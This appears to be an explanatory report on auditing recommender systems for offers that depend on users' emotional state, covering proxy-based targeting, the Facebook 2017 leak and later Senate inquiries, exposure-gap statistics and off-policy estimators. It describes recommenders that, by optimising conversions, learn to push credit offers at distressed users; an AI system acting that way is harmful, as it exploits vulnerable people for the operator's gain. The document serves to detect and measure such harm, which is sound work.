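# Auditing recommender systems for offers that depend on a user's emotional state

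## How a recommender can come to depend on a user's emotional state

A recommender system is software that chooses what to show a person from a stock too large to browse, such as films, posts, products, advertisements or loans. *Vulnerable by Design* (Nyhan, Griffith and colleagues) describes it as an AI system that pairs users with items based on their earlier interactions, which can be explicit, such as ratings, or implicit, such as clicks. Large shops, streaming services and social networks run recommender systems. This report is about offers, meaning anything a user can accept that takes money or time, such as a purchase, a credit line, a bet or another episode.

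State-contingent targeting means showing different offers to the same kind of user depending on their current emotional or compulsive state. A company can do this on purpose, but it can also happen when nobody has asked for it and no field in the data is called "distressed", because a recommender trained to produce sales will pick up whatever predicts sales. An audit tries to establish whether a deployed recommender does this.

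### How a recommender works

When a user visits, the service has a record of their purchases, clicks and searches, and it can also observe the hour, the device and the length of the current session. A neural network compresses the history into a user embedding, a list of numbers (often a few hundred) that summarises it. Training adjusts these numbers until the list as a whole helps predict what the user will do, and nobody assigns a meaning to any single number.

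A big service may hold millions of items, too many to assess one by one in the fraction of a second before the page loads. So a cheap first stage, candidate selection, cuts the stock to a few hundred. A common method gives every item an embedding too, and keeps the items whose numbers best match the user's. A slower and more accurate model then ranks the survivors. For each one it estimates the probability that this user, in this session, will respond as the company hopes, and often multiplies that by what the response is worth:

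score = P(response | user, session, item) × value of the response

The recommender usually shows the top-scoring item, though many systems sometimes show lower-ranked items to collect data on them. The policy is the whole rule, usually probabilistic, that the recommender uses to pick an offer given its inputs. The propensity is the probability the policy gave to the offer it showed.

The service then logs the inputs, the offer and the user's response, and periodically retrains its models on the log. If an offer sold well in a certain kind of session, the retrained models give it a higher estimate there, so the service shows it in more sessions of that kind and logs more examples. People at the company choose the target, such as conversions or watch time, and training finds the patterns that serve it, but no one decides who should see which offer.

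### States and traits

An emotional state is a temporary condition such as distress, loneliness or craving. In *Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities*, Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl (2023) distinguish states, such as momentary anxiety, from lasting traits, such as an anxiety disorder. They define a person as psychologically vulnerable if a permanent or momentary psychological characteristic makes it particularly difficult for that person to choose autonomously and to act fully aware of the consequences.

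Under this definition, sadness makes someone vulnerable only when it interferes with the choice they are making. Someone in no state to weigh up a bet may still be able to pick a film. Strümke and colleagues therefore pair each condition with a setting: feeling down with shopping as compensation, low impulse control with in-game purchases, and increased risk-taking with online gambling.

Auditors need to distinguish a user's emotional state, which can change from one week to the next, from traits, which set that user apart from other people. If a shop shows more loan offers to poor customers than to rich ones all year round, people may object, but this is not state-contingent targeting. An auditor can test for such targeting by comparing the offers shown to the same kind of user when calm and when distressed.

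Nyhan and colleagues argue that European and British rules mostly define vulnerable users by characteristics such as age or disability, and so place the cause in the user when it may lie in the system's design. They cite research in which using recommendations, together with loneliness, depression or low self-control, may lead to excessive video streaming. If that is right, the recommender may sometimes help to cause a user's compulsive state, including the four-hour session that later marks the user as compulsive.

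Emotional states are also harder to recognise than traits. Strümke and colleagues review a large literature on predicting personality and depression from digital traces, and report that momentary feelings have proved harder to predict. They also warn that much of the work on mental health relies on stand-ins for a diagnosis, and that the resulting models perform poorly on new data. But a recommender can come to depend on a user's mood even if it detects moods very poorly.

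### A worked example

Suppose a shopping app has room for one offer on its checkout page, either credit or an ordinary discount. If the app shows the credit offer, 20% of distressed users and 5% of other users accept it. If it shows the discount, 10% of each group accept it. These numbers are invented.

The app has no record of who is distressed. It does have a flag for long late-night sessions, which some engineer may have added for quite different reasons. The flag is a proxy, an observed variable that stands in for the unobserved state. Distressed users account for 40% of flagged sessions and 10% of unflagged ones, so the credit offer converts

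- in flagged sessions: 0.40 × 20% + 0.60 × 5% = 11%
- in unflagged sessions: 0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 5% = 6.5%

| Session | Distressed users | Credit offer converts | Ordinary offer converts | Offer that maximises conversions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40% | 11% | 10% | Credit |
| Unflagged | 10% | 6.5% | 10% | Ordinary |

A recommender that maximises conversions will therefore show the credit offer only in flagged sessions. It now has an inferred state, an estimate of the user's emotional state, although nobody built one. The estimate is poor, since six in ten flagged sessions belong to users who are not distressed. But the credit offer gets more conversions in any group of sessions where the distressed share p satisfies 20p + 5(1 − p) > 10, which means p > 1/3. Any proxy that picks out such a group is enough to make the offer depend on emotional state.

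A small gain for the company can come with a large difference in what distressed users see. Suppose the flag appears in one session in five. Distressed users then see the credit offer in half of their sessions and other users in about 14% of theirs. The exposure gap (the difference in how often users in one state and users in another see an offer) is about 36 percentage points. The company's overall conversion rate, however, rises only to 10.2%, from the 10% it would get by showing everyone the ordinary offer. A manager could easily overlook that gain, but an optimiser will still show the credit offer in flagged sessions if it has enough data to distinguish an 11% conversion rate from a 10% one. By a standard calculation, that takes roughly 15,000 flagged sessions for each offer, which is not many for a large platform.

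Deleting the flag that marks a user's emotional state would not necessarily help. If the hour and the session length remain among the inputs, the ranking model can reconstruct the flag. Strümke and colleagues invoke the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing cannot add information missing from the data. A recommender therefore cannot respond to a user's state if its inputs carry no trace of it. But the traces are often in ordinary data. For example, disturbed sleep, a common sign of a depressive episode, can show up as activity at odd hours.

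The evidence that distress changes what people accept is indirect. Strümke and colleagues cite clinical work in which compulsive buying was frequent among bipolar patients in a manic phase, and in which 29% of depressed patients also had an impulse control disorder. They also cite a study that found more stress relief among shoppers who spent more. These are associations, some of them in psychiatric patients, and none measures the take-up of a credit offer. They make some difference in conversion plausible, but they don't support the factor of four in the example.

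The same logic applies to feeds that sell nothing directly. Strümke and colleagues give an example in which depressed users engage more with hopeless content. The optimiser treats this like any other interest, including harmless ones such as taco recipes, so the feed shows these users more hopeless content.

### The Facebook document of 2017

On 1 May 2017, the newspaper *The Australian* reported on a leaked 23-page Facebook document, and people have disputed since then whether a large platform has targeted users by mood. According to Press Gazette, Facebook staff wrote the document for a bank that advertised in Australia. BuzzFeed News reported in *Facebook Created A Report That Described How Advertisers Could Target Insecure Teenagers* that, according to the document, algorithms could tell from posts and contacts when users as young as 14 felt "worthless" or "insecure", and advertisers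 could reach them at moments when they needed "a confidence boost". BetaNews reported that the document covered 1.9 million high-school pupils, 1.5 million tertiary students and 3 million young workers. It also quoted a passage about emotional states rather than traits, which described how moods shift from anticipation early in the week to reflection at the weekend.

Facebook replied at once in *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting*, calling the article's premise misleading and stating that the company "does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state". It said that an Australian researcher had done the analysis on anonymous and aggregated data to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that nobody had ever used it to target ads. Facebook admitted that the research had bypassed its review process.

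The denial covers only the tools that Facebook offered to advertisers and the use of one piece of research. A platform could truthfully make the same statement even if its own ranking model had learned the rule in the credit example, because the model can learn that rule without advertisers having a tool for it.

The matter came up again in 2025, when Sarah Wynn-Williams, who had joined Facebook (now Meta) in 2011 and worked on its policy team, testified to a Senate subcommittee. She said that emotional targeting was widespread throughout her years there, and that the company identified teenagers in a fragile state and sold access to them (Wynn-Williams, 2025, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*). In support, her written answers cite marketing research from 2016 on how brands can "tap into emotions" and a patent application on inferring personality characteristics, including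 emotional stability, which is a trait rather than a temporary state. Neither document shows an ad reaching a teenager because of how the teenager felt that day. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims" and referred back to its 2017 statement (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Meta allegedly targeted ads at teens based on their emotional state*).

Senator Chuck Grassley (2025), chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, quoted internal Facebook messages in an April letter to Meta. While Facebook staff were working out how to answer *The Australian*, Joel Kaplan, then vice president for global public policy, asked whether the company was unable to confirm that it did not target people on the basis of insecurity or feelings. "That's correct, unfortunately," replied Rob Sherman, then deputy chief privacy officer. Grassley considers the public denial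 misleading because of this exchange. However, the exchange is not an admission, since one would equally expect it from executives who did not know what their own systems had learned.

In September 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley's office published a further letter in *Grassley, Blackburn, Hawley Demand Answers on Meta's Emotional Targeting of Children* (2025). The senators noted that Meta had not questioned the accuracy of the messages. They had also obtained a draft presentation of a 2014 Facebook study of 1,000 people aged 13 to 24, on the emotional triggers that lead them to spread branded content. The senators wrote that the study appears to contradict the 2017 statement. That seems a stretch, because a study written for brands and agencies is evidence of commercial interest in young people's emotions but is not a means of delivering ads. Meta had sent the committee research that was already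 public and pointed to a policy on new targeting segments that it had updated after the 2017 article.

Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley (2026) complained in March 2026 that Meta had still not fully answered, and MLex reported that Grassley renewed his questions in July. A large court case that summer did not settle the point either, as it concerned addictive design, misleading statements and children's data, not ads chosen by mood. The states that took Meta to trial in August accused it of algorithms that "encourage compulsive use" among minors, which Meta denied, according to NPR's *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off* (2026). PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reported that the parties announced the settlement eight days after the trial began. Nine years of leaks, testimony and letters have produced evidence about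 what people at Facebook studied and wrote to each other, but very little about which users saw which ads.

### What an auditor has to find out

Auditors look for the missing evidence by asking whether offers differ with a user's emotional state, whether the recommender's policy causes the difference, and whether the difference is exploitative.

An auditor might find that distressed users see far more credit offers than calm ones even if the recommender's policy does not respond to distress. People with chronically low bank balances may be distressed more often, and the recommender may show them credit offers every day, however they feel. The policy would then be responding only to a lasting financial trait. To establish that it responds to emotional state, the auditor has to show that the same kind of user would have received different offers in a different state.

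Even then, the response might help the user. Strümke and colleagues point out that Facebook has offered suicide prevention tools for more than a decade. A service that shows a helpline to people in despair is also responding to their emotional state. Whether a response exploits the user depends on how the offer affects the person who takes it, which needs separate tests.

How much an auditor can find out depends on their access to the system. Someone inside the company can read the logs together with the propensities, inspect the embeddings, change an input and re-run the model, or experiment on live traffic. But the company pays them, so they may not be independent, and Sherman's reply suggests that even senior staff may not readily know the answer. A regulator, or a researcher who has been granted data, depends on what the company provides, which may be logs without the model that produced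 them. Strümke and colleagues think that only regulatory and supervisory authorities can demand access to proprietary models, and that research groups cannot expect it.

An outside auditor has only accounts on the platform. The auditor can see the offers those accounts receive, but not the scores behind them. Because the auditor controls how each account behaves, they can make two accounts differ in a single respect. The weakness of this method is that an account scripted to look distressed may not behave like a distressed person.

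Nearly all of these auditors also lack a reliable record of who was distressed and when. Strümke and colleagues describe several checks that would need such a record, but advise against collecting it because they consider a data set of vulnerable people too dangerous to create and store. They suggest using synthetic data instead.

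## Measuring from logs who was shown what

An auditor with access to a service's logs can begin by counting how often distressed and other users saw each offer. Take another invented shopping app that fills one slot at checkout with either a credit offer or a discount, this time choosing partly at random. Its log covers 5,000 sessions and flags the user as distressed in 1,000 of them. The app showed the credit offer in 800 of the flagged sessions and in 1,200 of the 4,000 unflagged ones. The flag is only a proxy for the user's state, but for now it can be treated as correct.

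### The raw exposure gap

The raw exposure gap is the difference between two shares:

raw gap = P(credit offer | flagged) − P(credit offer | unflagged) = 80% − 30% = 50 points

Researchers who study algorithmic discrimination use the same measure, which they call statistical parity. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) define it in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* as the rate at which a group receives a decision minus the rate for everyone else.

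An auditor who wants to know how the deployed policy behaved can compute the gap by averaging over the log, because that policy chose every offer in it. This does not require off-policy evaluation, which estimates from logs what would have happened under a different policy. In *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020) released logs from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which for seven days in 2019 picked items at random for some page views and with a learning algorithm for others. They calculated each policy's click rate by averaging the clicks in its own log, and got 0.35% for random choice and 0.50% for the algorithm. They needed off-policy methods only to estimate one policy's click rate from the other's log.

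If the log also records propensities, the auditor can average those instead of counting offers. For a session where the policy gave the credit offer a probability of 0.7, the auditor enters 0.7 whichever offer the app showed. The averages estimate the same gap without the noise from the app's random draws.

### Adjusting for legitimate inputs

In the example, the flagged sessions have more large baskets, and credit is more useful for a large purchase. Distressed users might therefore see more credit offers for a reason that most people would accept.

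| Session | Basket | Sessions | Credit offers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Large | 700 | 630 | 90% |
| Flagged | Small | 300 | 170 | 57% |
| Unflagged | Large | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
| Unflagged | Small | 3,000 | 600 | 20% |

The auditor can work out how often unflagged sessions would have had the credit offer if 70% of their baskets had been large, as in the flagged sessions. The answer is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%. The adjusted gap is therefore 80% − 48% = 32 points, and the difference in baskets accounts for the other 18. In general, with x standing for the legitimate inputs,

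adjusted gap = Σₓ P(x | flagged) × [P(credit offer | flagged, x) − P(credit offer | unflagged, x)]

This too describes the deployed policy, so the auditor can compute it straight from the log.

*A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) uses the term "unexplained difference" for the part of a gap that legitimate variables don't explain. Its size depends somewhat on the weights. If the auditor uses the unflagged sessions' mix of baskets instead of the flagged sessions' mix, the gap is 35 points. A formula in *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023), which averages the two groups' rates for each kind of basket, gives 33.5. The flagged mix seems the natural choice because it describes the sessions in which the suspected targeting took place, but the auditor should choose the weights before seeing the results.

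Adjustment also needs both flagged and unflagged sessions at every value of x. If only flagged users have very large baskets, the log contains no unflagged users to compare them with. As the number of inputs grows, most combinations of values have few or no sessions, so auditors usually turn to a regression, which estimates the missing comparisons by assuming how the inputs relate to the outcome.

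### When adjustment hides the targeting

Whether 32 or 50 is the better figure depends on why the flagged sessions have larger baskets. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) describes how an auditor can go wrong by omitting a variable that matters or including one that should be left out.

Adjusting for too few variables causes omitted-variable bias. In the earlier example of chronically low bank balances, an auditor who left out the balance would mistake the recommender's response to a lasting trait for a response to distress.

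Included-variable bias comes from adjusting for something that is itself part of the problem. Jung and colleagues take their example from the US Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma for promotion, which excluded many black employees and had little to do with how well anyone did the job. A regression that controlled for the diploma would have shrunk the racial gap, even though the court had to judge the diploma rule itself. They also note that an analysis of redlining, the practice of refusing mortgages to people from minority neighbourhoods, would find no discrimination if it controlled for neighbourhood.

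In the credit example, basket size could play the same role as the diploma. Compulsive buying may fill the baskets, and the recommender may have learned that people with full baskets accept credit. If so, the 18 points that the adjustment removed are part of the targeting, and the raw gap is the better measure. If the flagged users just happened to be buying furniture, the adjusted gap is better. The counts are consistent with both explanations, so the auditor needs other evidence, such as what the same people bought in calmer weeks.

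An auditor can reasonably adjust for what was fixed before the emotional state began, such as region, income band or purchases in earlier months, but should be wary of anything the state can change, including the hour, session length, recent searches and the basket. Even a well-chosen variable does not automatically support a causal claim, such as that the gap would shrink by 18 points if distressed users had the same baskets as calm ones. According to *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017), such a claim needs a further assumption, roughly that basket size is as good as random among users who are alike in the other recorded respects.

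With several months of logs, the auditor can compare each user's flagged sessions with the same user's unflagged ones. This comparison removes the influence of every lasting trait, recorded or not, and comes close to the definition of state-contingent targeting. However, it covers only people who appear in both states, and it cannot remove the influence of things that vary with mood, such as how long ago payday was.

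Jung and colleagues propose a method called risk-adjusted regression to avoid both errors. They use all the available data to estimate the one quantity the decision should depend on, then compare groups at equal values of that estimate. They also check how much an unmeasured factor could change the result. They applied the method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York, where the relevant quantity was the probability that the person had a weapon. At equal risk, officers searched black and Hispanic people more often than white people, and the disparity was substantially larger than in a regression that controlled for all the available variables.

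For a credit offer, an auditor might adjust for the probability that the user can repay without hardship, but should not adjust for the probability that the user accepts. The conversion-maximising recommender described earlier chooses offers by predicted acceptance alone, so distressed and calm users with the same predictions always see the same offer. An auditor who adjusted for those predictions would find no gap, however heavily the recommender relied on distress. A company makes the same adjustment when it explains its exposure gap by saying that it shows people what is "relevant" to them.

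Statistics cannot determine which inputs are legitimate. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) assigns that choice to legal and domain experts, and cites a proposal that courts make it case by case. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) suggests that a lender auditing its own decisions would want the gap both with and without adjustment for creditworthiness. To make the choice visible, an auditor of the shopping app should likewise publish both figures, 50 and 32, and the reasons for and against adjusting for baskets.

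### How much of the gap could be chance

If the 5,000 sessions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the raw gap would run from about 47 to 53 points. They are unlikely to be, because users come back, and someone who saw the credit offer on Monday will probably see it again on Thursday. Suppose that 100 people account for all the flagged sessions and 400 others for the unflagged ones, with ten sessions each, and that each person always sees the same offer. The log then holds only 500 independent observations, and the interval widens to between 41 and 59 points.

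Allowing for dependence between observations would not eliminate a gap of 50 points, but it might eliminate a gap of three. In *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data*, Bakshy and Eckles (2013) repeatedly split Facebook users at random into groups that the company had treated identically, and tested for differences in click rates. A sound test should find a difference in 5% of such comparisons. On two weeks of search data, the usual test, which treats every observation as independent, would have found one in nearly 50%.

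The remedy is to resample whole users. The auditor draws users at random from the log, with replacement, keeps all of each user's sessions, recomputes the gap, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. In Bakshy and Eckles's comparisons, this brought the error rate back to about 5%. Items can also make intervals too narrow, since a single popular credit campaign may supply most of the offers in the log. In simulations where an experiment affected some items and not others, 95% intervals that allowed only for users contained the true value as little as 87.5% of the time, even with moderate variation between items. Resampling both users and items is safer, though it makes the intervals slightly too wide.

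A real shop has hundreds of offers. If an auditor tests 200 of them at the 5% level and the policy ignores emotional state, about ten will show a statistically significant gap by chance. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) handles the same problem for many groups of people with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. To apply it to offers, the auditor computes a p-value for each one, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the true gap were zero. The auditor then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank × 5% / 200, and flags that offer and all those before it. On average, no more than about 5% of the flags should be false.

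*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) proves this guarantee only for large samples when the groups do not overlap, and for overlapping groups when the outcome is binary. Whether an app shows an offer is a binary outcome, so the proof fits an audit of one offer across many overlapping groups of users. It is less clear that the proof fits many offers competing for one slot, where showing credit offers more often means showing other offers less often.

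Rare states make all this harder. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, includes a formula for the smallest gap that an audit of a given size can reliably detect. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, it comes to

smallest detectable gap ≈ 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the overall rate and n the size of the smaller group. In the shopping example p is 40%, so 1,000 flagged sessions are enough to detect a gap of about 6 points. If only 1% of sessions were distressed, the same log would contain 50 of them, and the smallest detectable gap would be about 27 points. To detect 5 points, the auditor would need some 1,500 distressed sessions and therefore a log of 150,000. The formula assumes two groups of equal size, and about half as many would do when the calm group is very large, but repeat visits push the number up again.

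In very small groups, even a large disparity may not be statistically significant. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if 30% of the population receives a decision, at least six people in a group of ten must receive it before the excess counts as significant. For small counts they replace the usual interval with a Bayesian one, which is usable but wide. In *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a test detected a planted gap of 15 points in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating a group that fails the test as unresolved and looking at other evidence, such as which features the system uses. Auditors of rare emotional states should follow this advice, because it is easy to find no significant gap when the sample is small enough.

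### What a usable log must hold

An auditor can compute the counts in the example from only three columns (the flag, the basket and the offer), but needs much more information to interpret the gap.

- The inputs exactly as the recommender received them. Companies overwrite profiles, and today's profile may not match the one the recommender used in March. Zinkevich, in *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to Google's engineering practice, advises saving the features at the moment of use.
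- The candidate set, meaning the offers that the recommender could have shown in that session.
- The propensities, preferably for every candidate. Saito and colleagues' data include the probability of each item at each of three positions on the page.
- The model version.
- The time of each event, to the second if possible. If the app sets its distress flag at the end of a long session, the credit offer may have caused the long session.
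- Outcomes beyond the click, such as returns, missed repayments, complaints and cancellations. The exposure gap doesn't depend on them, but any judgement about harm does.

Leaving out the model version can produce a gap in offers between distressed and other sessions even when no version treats them differently. Suppose one version shows the credit offer in 20% of all sessions in November, and its replacement shows it in 60% of all sessions in December. Neither takes any account of emotional state, and within each version the gap is zero. If 10% of November's sessions and 30% of December's are distressed, and the months are equally busy, the pooled log shows credit offers in 50% of distressed sessions and 37.5% of the rest.

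Logs often lack candidate sets. Zinkevich warns that engineers commonly log only what users saw, which makes the data useless for working out why a user did not see something. *Not All Candidates are Created Equal* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a step called pre-ranking at the Chinese news platform Toutiao, which cuts thousands of retrieved items to a few hundred before the main model ranks them. If a step like that removed the discount from distressed sessions, the main model would show credit because the discount was no longer available to it, and an auditor who examined only that model would find no fault with it. A large platform can keep records of rejected items, since Tong and colleagues trained their system on items rejected at each stage as well as those shown, and released a data set that includes both.

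In advertising, the ads a user can be shown also depend on whom each advertiser chose to target. In *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*, Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023) built their own log from outside the company, using a browser extension that recorded the ads shown to 132 people over three months. Older participants saw more deceptive ads and more clickbait. To separate the effect of advertisers' targeting from Facebook's own effect, the researchers looked at ads that every adult in the United States was eligible to see. Demographic skews persisted among these ads, which points to Facebook's delivery algorithm. The study compares people by lasting traits such as age and race, but the same method would work for emotional states if the participants' moods were known.

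### A 2026 audit of a news app

Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, shows that a real log can lack much of this information, even when the auditor is an insider. Park audited a mobile news app using the platform's own records from January to June 2026, which covered 1,583 user profiles, 95,143 recommended items and 17,512 clicks. The audit compared what users said they wanted, what the app recommended and what users opened. It did not examine emotional states.

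For 11,440 clicks, the log held a list of recommendations for the same user on the same day, and the clicked article was on that list in 11.29% of cases. Park calculated that this would happen by chance in 9.13% of cases, using lists of the same length drawn at random from everything the app had recommended to anyone that day. The difference is 2.16 points, with a 95% interval of 0.64 to 4.37 from resampling whole users. Lists of the articles most often recommended to other users that day would have contained 9.52% of the clicked articles, which reduces the difference to 1.77 points.

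Most reading in the app began outside the recommendation slot, with 65.4% of clicks coming from headline modules. An audit of offers that logs only the slot would therefore miss a company that keeps it neutral but sends credit offers to distressed users by notification.

Park also found that a raw gap between recommendations and clicks can come largely from unequal counts. Recommendations scored 0.288 higher than clicks for variety, on a scale where 1 means an even spread over categories. But the app recommended far more articles than people opened, and a handful of clicks can't cover many categories. When Park randomly cut each user's recommendations down to their number of clicks, the gap fell to 0.032 among users with at least five clicks and to about 0.010 among those with at least ten. Clicks were still more concentrated on another measure, which tracks how far a few categories dominate.

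Park makes no causal claims from these results and does not estimate how ranking, interface design or recommendations affected what people read. Park does not attribute the 2.16 points to personalisation, because popular or prominently placed stories could appear in both the lists and the clicks anyway, and does not blame the narrower range of clicks on either the algorithm or the users. This caution is partly due to gaps in the records. The log did not show whether a recommended item ever appeared on the screen, or whether the recommendation came before the click that day. It held each user's current profile but no earlier versions. Distress may last a single evening, and an auditor who added a distress flag to this log still could not tell whether the app made its recommendations before or after the user's mood changed.

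## Estimating what a state-blind policy would have done

An exposure gap of 50 points means that flagged users see far more credit offers, but they may be no worse off for it. To find out, an auditor can estimate how the flagged sessions would have turned out under a state-blind policy, which ignores the inferred state. A company could test such a policy on a random half of its users. An auditor who cannot order an experiment has to use off-policy evaluation on the existing logs.

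Suppose the shopping app's log also records whether each user missed a payment in the following three months, and the auditor takes a missed payment as the measure of harm. The 1,000 flagged sessions look like this:

| Offer shown | Sessions | Missed payments | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 800 | 240 | 30% |
| Discount | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Either | 1,000 | 250 | 25% |

The state-blind policy in this example shows the credit offer with a probability of 30% in every session, the app's current rate for unflagged sessions. An auditor could instead choose, for example, a policy that keeps the total number of credit offers the same. That policy would show the offer in 40% of all sessions, so users in unflagged sessions would see it more often than they do now. The auditor should state which policy they used for comparison, because the estimate depends on it.

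To keep the arithmetic short, the example ignores basket size and assumes the app showed the credit offer with probability 0.8 in every flagged session.

### Inverse propensity weighting

The log records an outcome only for the offer the user saw. Nobody knows whether someone who missed a payment after a credit offer would also have missed one after a discount. But because the app chose offers partly at random, the auditor can give more weight to users who saw the discount and use them to represent similar users who did not.

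Let x be the recommender's inputs, a the offer, r(x, a) the expected harm, π₀ the deployed policy and π the state-blind one. The harm rate under the state-blind policy is

V(π) = average over sessions of Σₐ π(a | x) × r(x, a)

Multiplying and dividing each term by π₀(a | x) changes nothing:

V(π) = average over sessions of Σₐ π₀(a | x) × [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] × r(x, a)

This is now an average over offers drawn by the deployed policy, and the log is a sample of exactly those. The auditor can therefore estimate it by multiplying each logged outcome by a weight w, the ratio in square brackets:

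V_IPW = (1/n) × Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ

Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, derive the same formula for ads on Microsoft's search engine Bing. They point out that everything the two policies have in common cancels out of the ratio, so the auditor needs no model of how users behave.

In the example, the weights are 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 for a credit offer and 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5 for a discount. The estimated harm rate is

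(240 × 0.375 + 10 × 3.5) / 1,000 = 12.5%

The estimated missed-payment rate under the state-blind policy is 12.5%, half the actual rate of 25%, or about 125 fewer missed payments per thousand flagged sessions. If the policy offered credit in 40% of sessions, the rate would be 15%. Both estimates assume that no unlogged factor, such as a bank balance the app used, influenced both the offer and the payment.

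The estimate depends heavily on the 200 discount sessions. One more missed payment among them would raise it by 0.35 points, against 0.04 points for one more after a credit offer. Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IPS*, a study of ad ranking at Meta, monitor this kind of imbalance with the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

Here the effective sample size is 1,000² / 2,562.5, or about 390, so the 1,000 logged sessions are roughly as informative as 390 sessions collected under the state-blind policy itself. This is only a guide because the formula doesn't use the outcomes, so the auditor should also compute a confidence interval. The 95% interval would run from about 10% to 15% if the sessions were independent, but repeat visits would widen it.

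Auditors should compute the effective sample size for the flagged sessions alone. In the unflagged sessions the two policies agree and every weight is 1, so the effective sample size for the whole log is about 3,800 out of 5,000. That looks adequate but hides the weaker evidence for the flagged sessions, which are the subject of the audit. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) warns more generally that where two policies overlap little, the data may barely constrain an estimate that looks favourable for a subgroup. If the log had only 50 distressed sessions, as in the earlier rare-state example, their effective sample size would be about 20.

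### Three alternatives

The weights should average 1, but chance can push the average up or down. If the app had happened to show the discount in 190 flagged sessions and not 200, the weights would add up to about 969. The estimated shares of users who did and did not miss a payment would then add up to only 97%. The self-normalised estimator prevents this by dividing by the sum of the weights:

V_SN = Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

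The price is a small bias, which shrinks as the log grows. Many practitioners use this estimator because it is usually less noisy, but Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, show that a better choice normally exists. They consider estimators of the form

V_β = β + (1/n) × Σᵢ wᵢ(rᵢ − β)

Setting β to 0 gives plain weighting. In large logs, self-normalising amounts to setting β to the harm rate the auditor is trying to estimate, 0.125 in the example. Their formula for the best β gives 0.02, which is closer to 0 than to 0.125. Self-normalising therefore makes this estimate slightly worse, with a standard error of 1.25 points against 1.19 for plain weighting. The difference is small here but can be large when the two policies differ more.

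The direct method needs no propensities. The auditor fits a model r̂(x, a) that predicts the outcome, and averages its predictions over the offers the state-blind policy would have shown:

V_DM = (1/n) × Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) × r̂(xᵢ, a)

*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) explains that analysts typically fit the model without regard to the policy under evaluation, so it may be inaccurate for the offers that policy would make most often. A state-blind policy would show flagged users mostly discounts, and the log has few such cases. If the model predicted a harm rate of 10% after a discount when the true rate is 5%, the estimate for the policy would be 16%.

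The doubly robust estimator starts from the model and uses the weights to correct it:

V_DR = (1/n) × Σᵢ [Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) × r̂(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ(rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ))]

In the example, the faulty model predicts 20 missed payments in the 200 discount sessions, but the log contains only 10. Multiplying the excess of 10 by the weight of 3.5 and dividing by 1,000 gives a correction of 3.5 percentage points, which brings the estimate from 16% back to 12.5%. Dudík and colleagues prove that the estimator is unbiased if either the model or the propensities are correct.

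The propensities can also be wrong, for instance because a later stage of the system changed the offers without logging the change. The table shows what happens if the auditor believes the app showed the credit offer with a probability of 0.9 when the true probability is 0.8.

| Estimator | Both right | Model wrong | Propensities wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity weighting | 12.5% | 12.5% | 15% | 15% |
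| Self-normalised | 12.5% | 12.5% | 9% | 9% |
| Direct method | 12.5% | 16% | 12.5% | 16% |
| Doubly robust | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 9% |

When both the propensities and the outcome model are wrong, the doubly robust estimate is further from the truth than the plain weighted estimate. An auditor can easily detect a problem by checking the average weight, which should be close to 1. With the wrong propensities, it is 1.67.

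A model also looks more accurate than it is on the sessions used to fit it. *Debiased Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendation Systems* (Narita, Yasui and Yata, 2021) therefore uses cross-fitting, which splits the log in two, fits a model on each half, applies each model to the other half, and averages the results.

### Missing support

Every weight has a propensity in its denominator, so the method requires support, meaning that the deployed policy must sometimes have shown each offer that the state-blind policy would show. Suppose the app always showed flagged users the credit offer, and 300 of the 1,000 missed a payment. Every weight would then be 0.3, and there would be no discount sessions to weight up.

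The formulas still produce numbers. Plain weighting gives 9%, which would be correct only if nobody who saw a discount ever missed a payment, and self-normalising gives 30%, which would be correct only if discounts did as much harm as credit. Bottou and colleagues caution that self-normalising gives erroneous results when the log covers some possibilities poorly. The direct method might give a more believable figure by extrapolating from unflagged users, but that figure could not be confirmed from the log.

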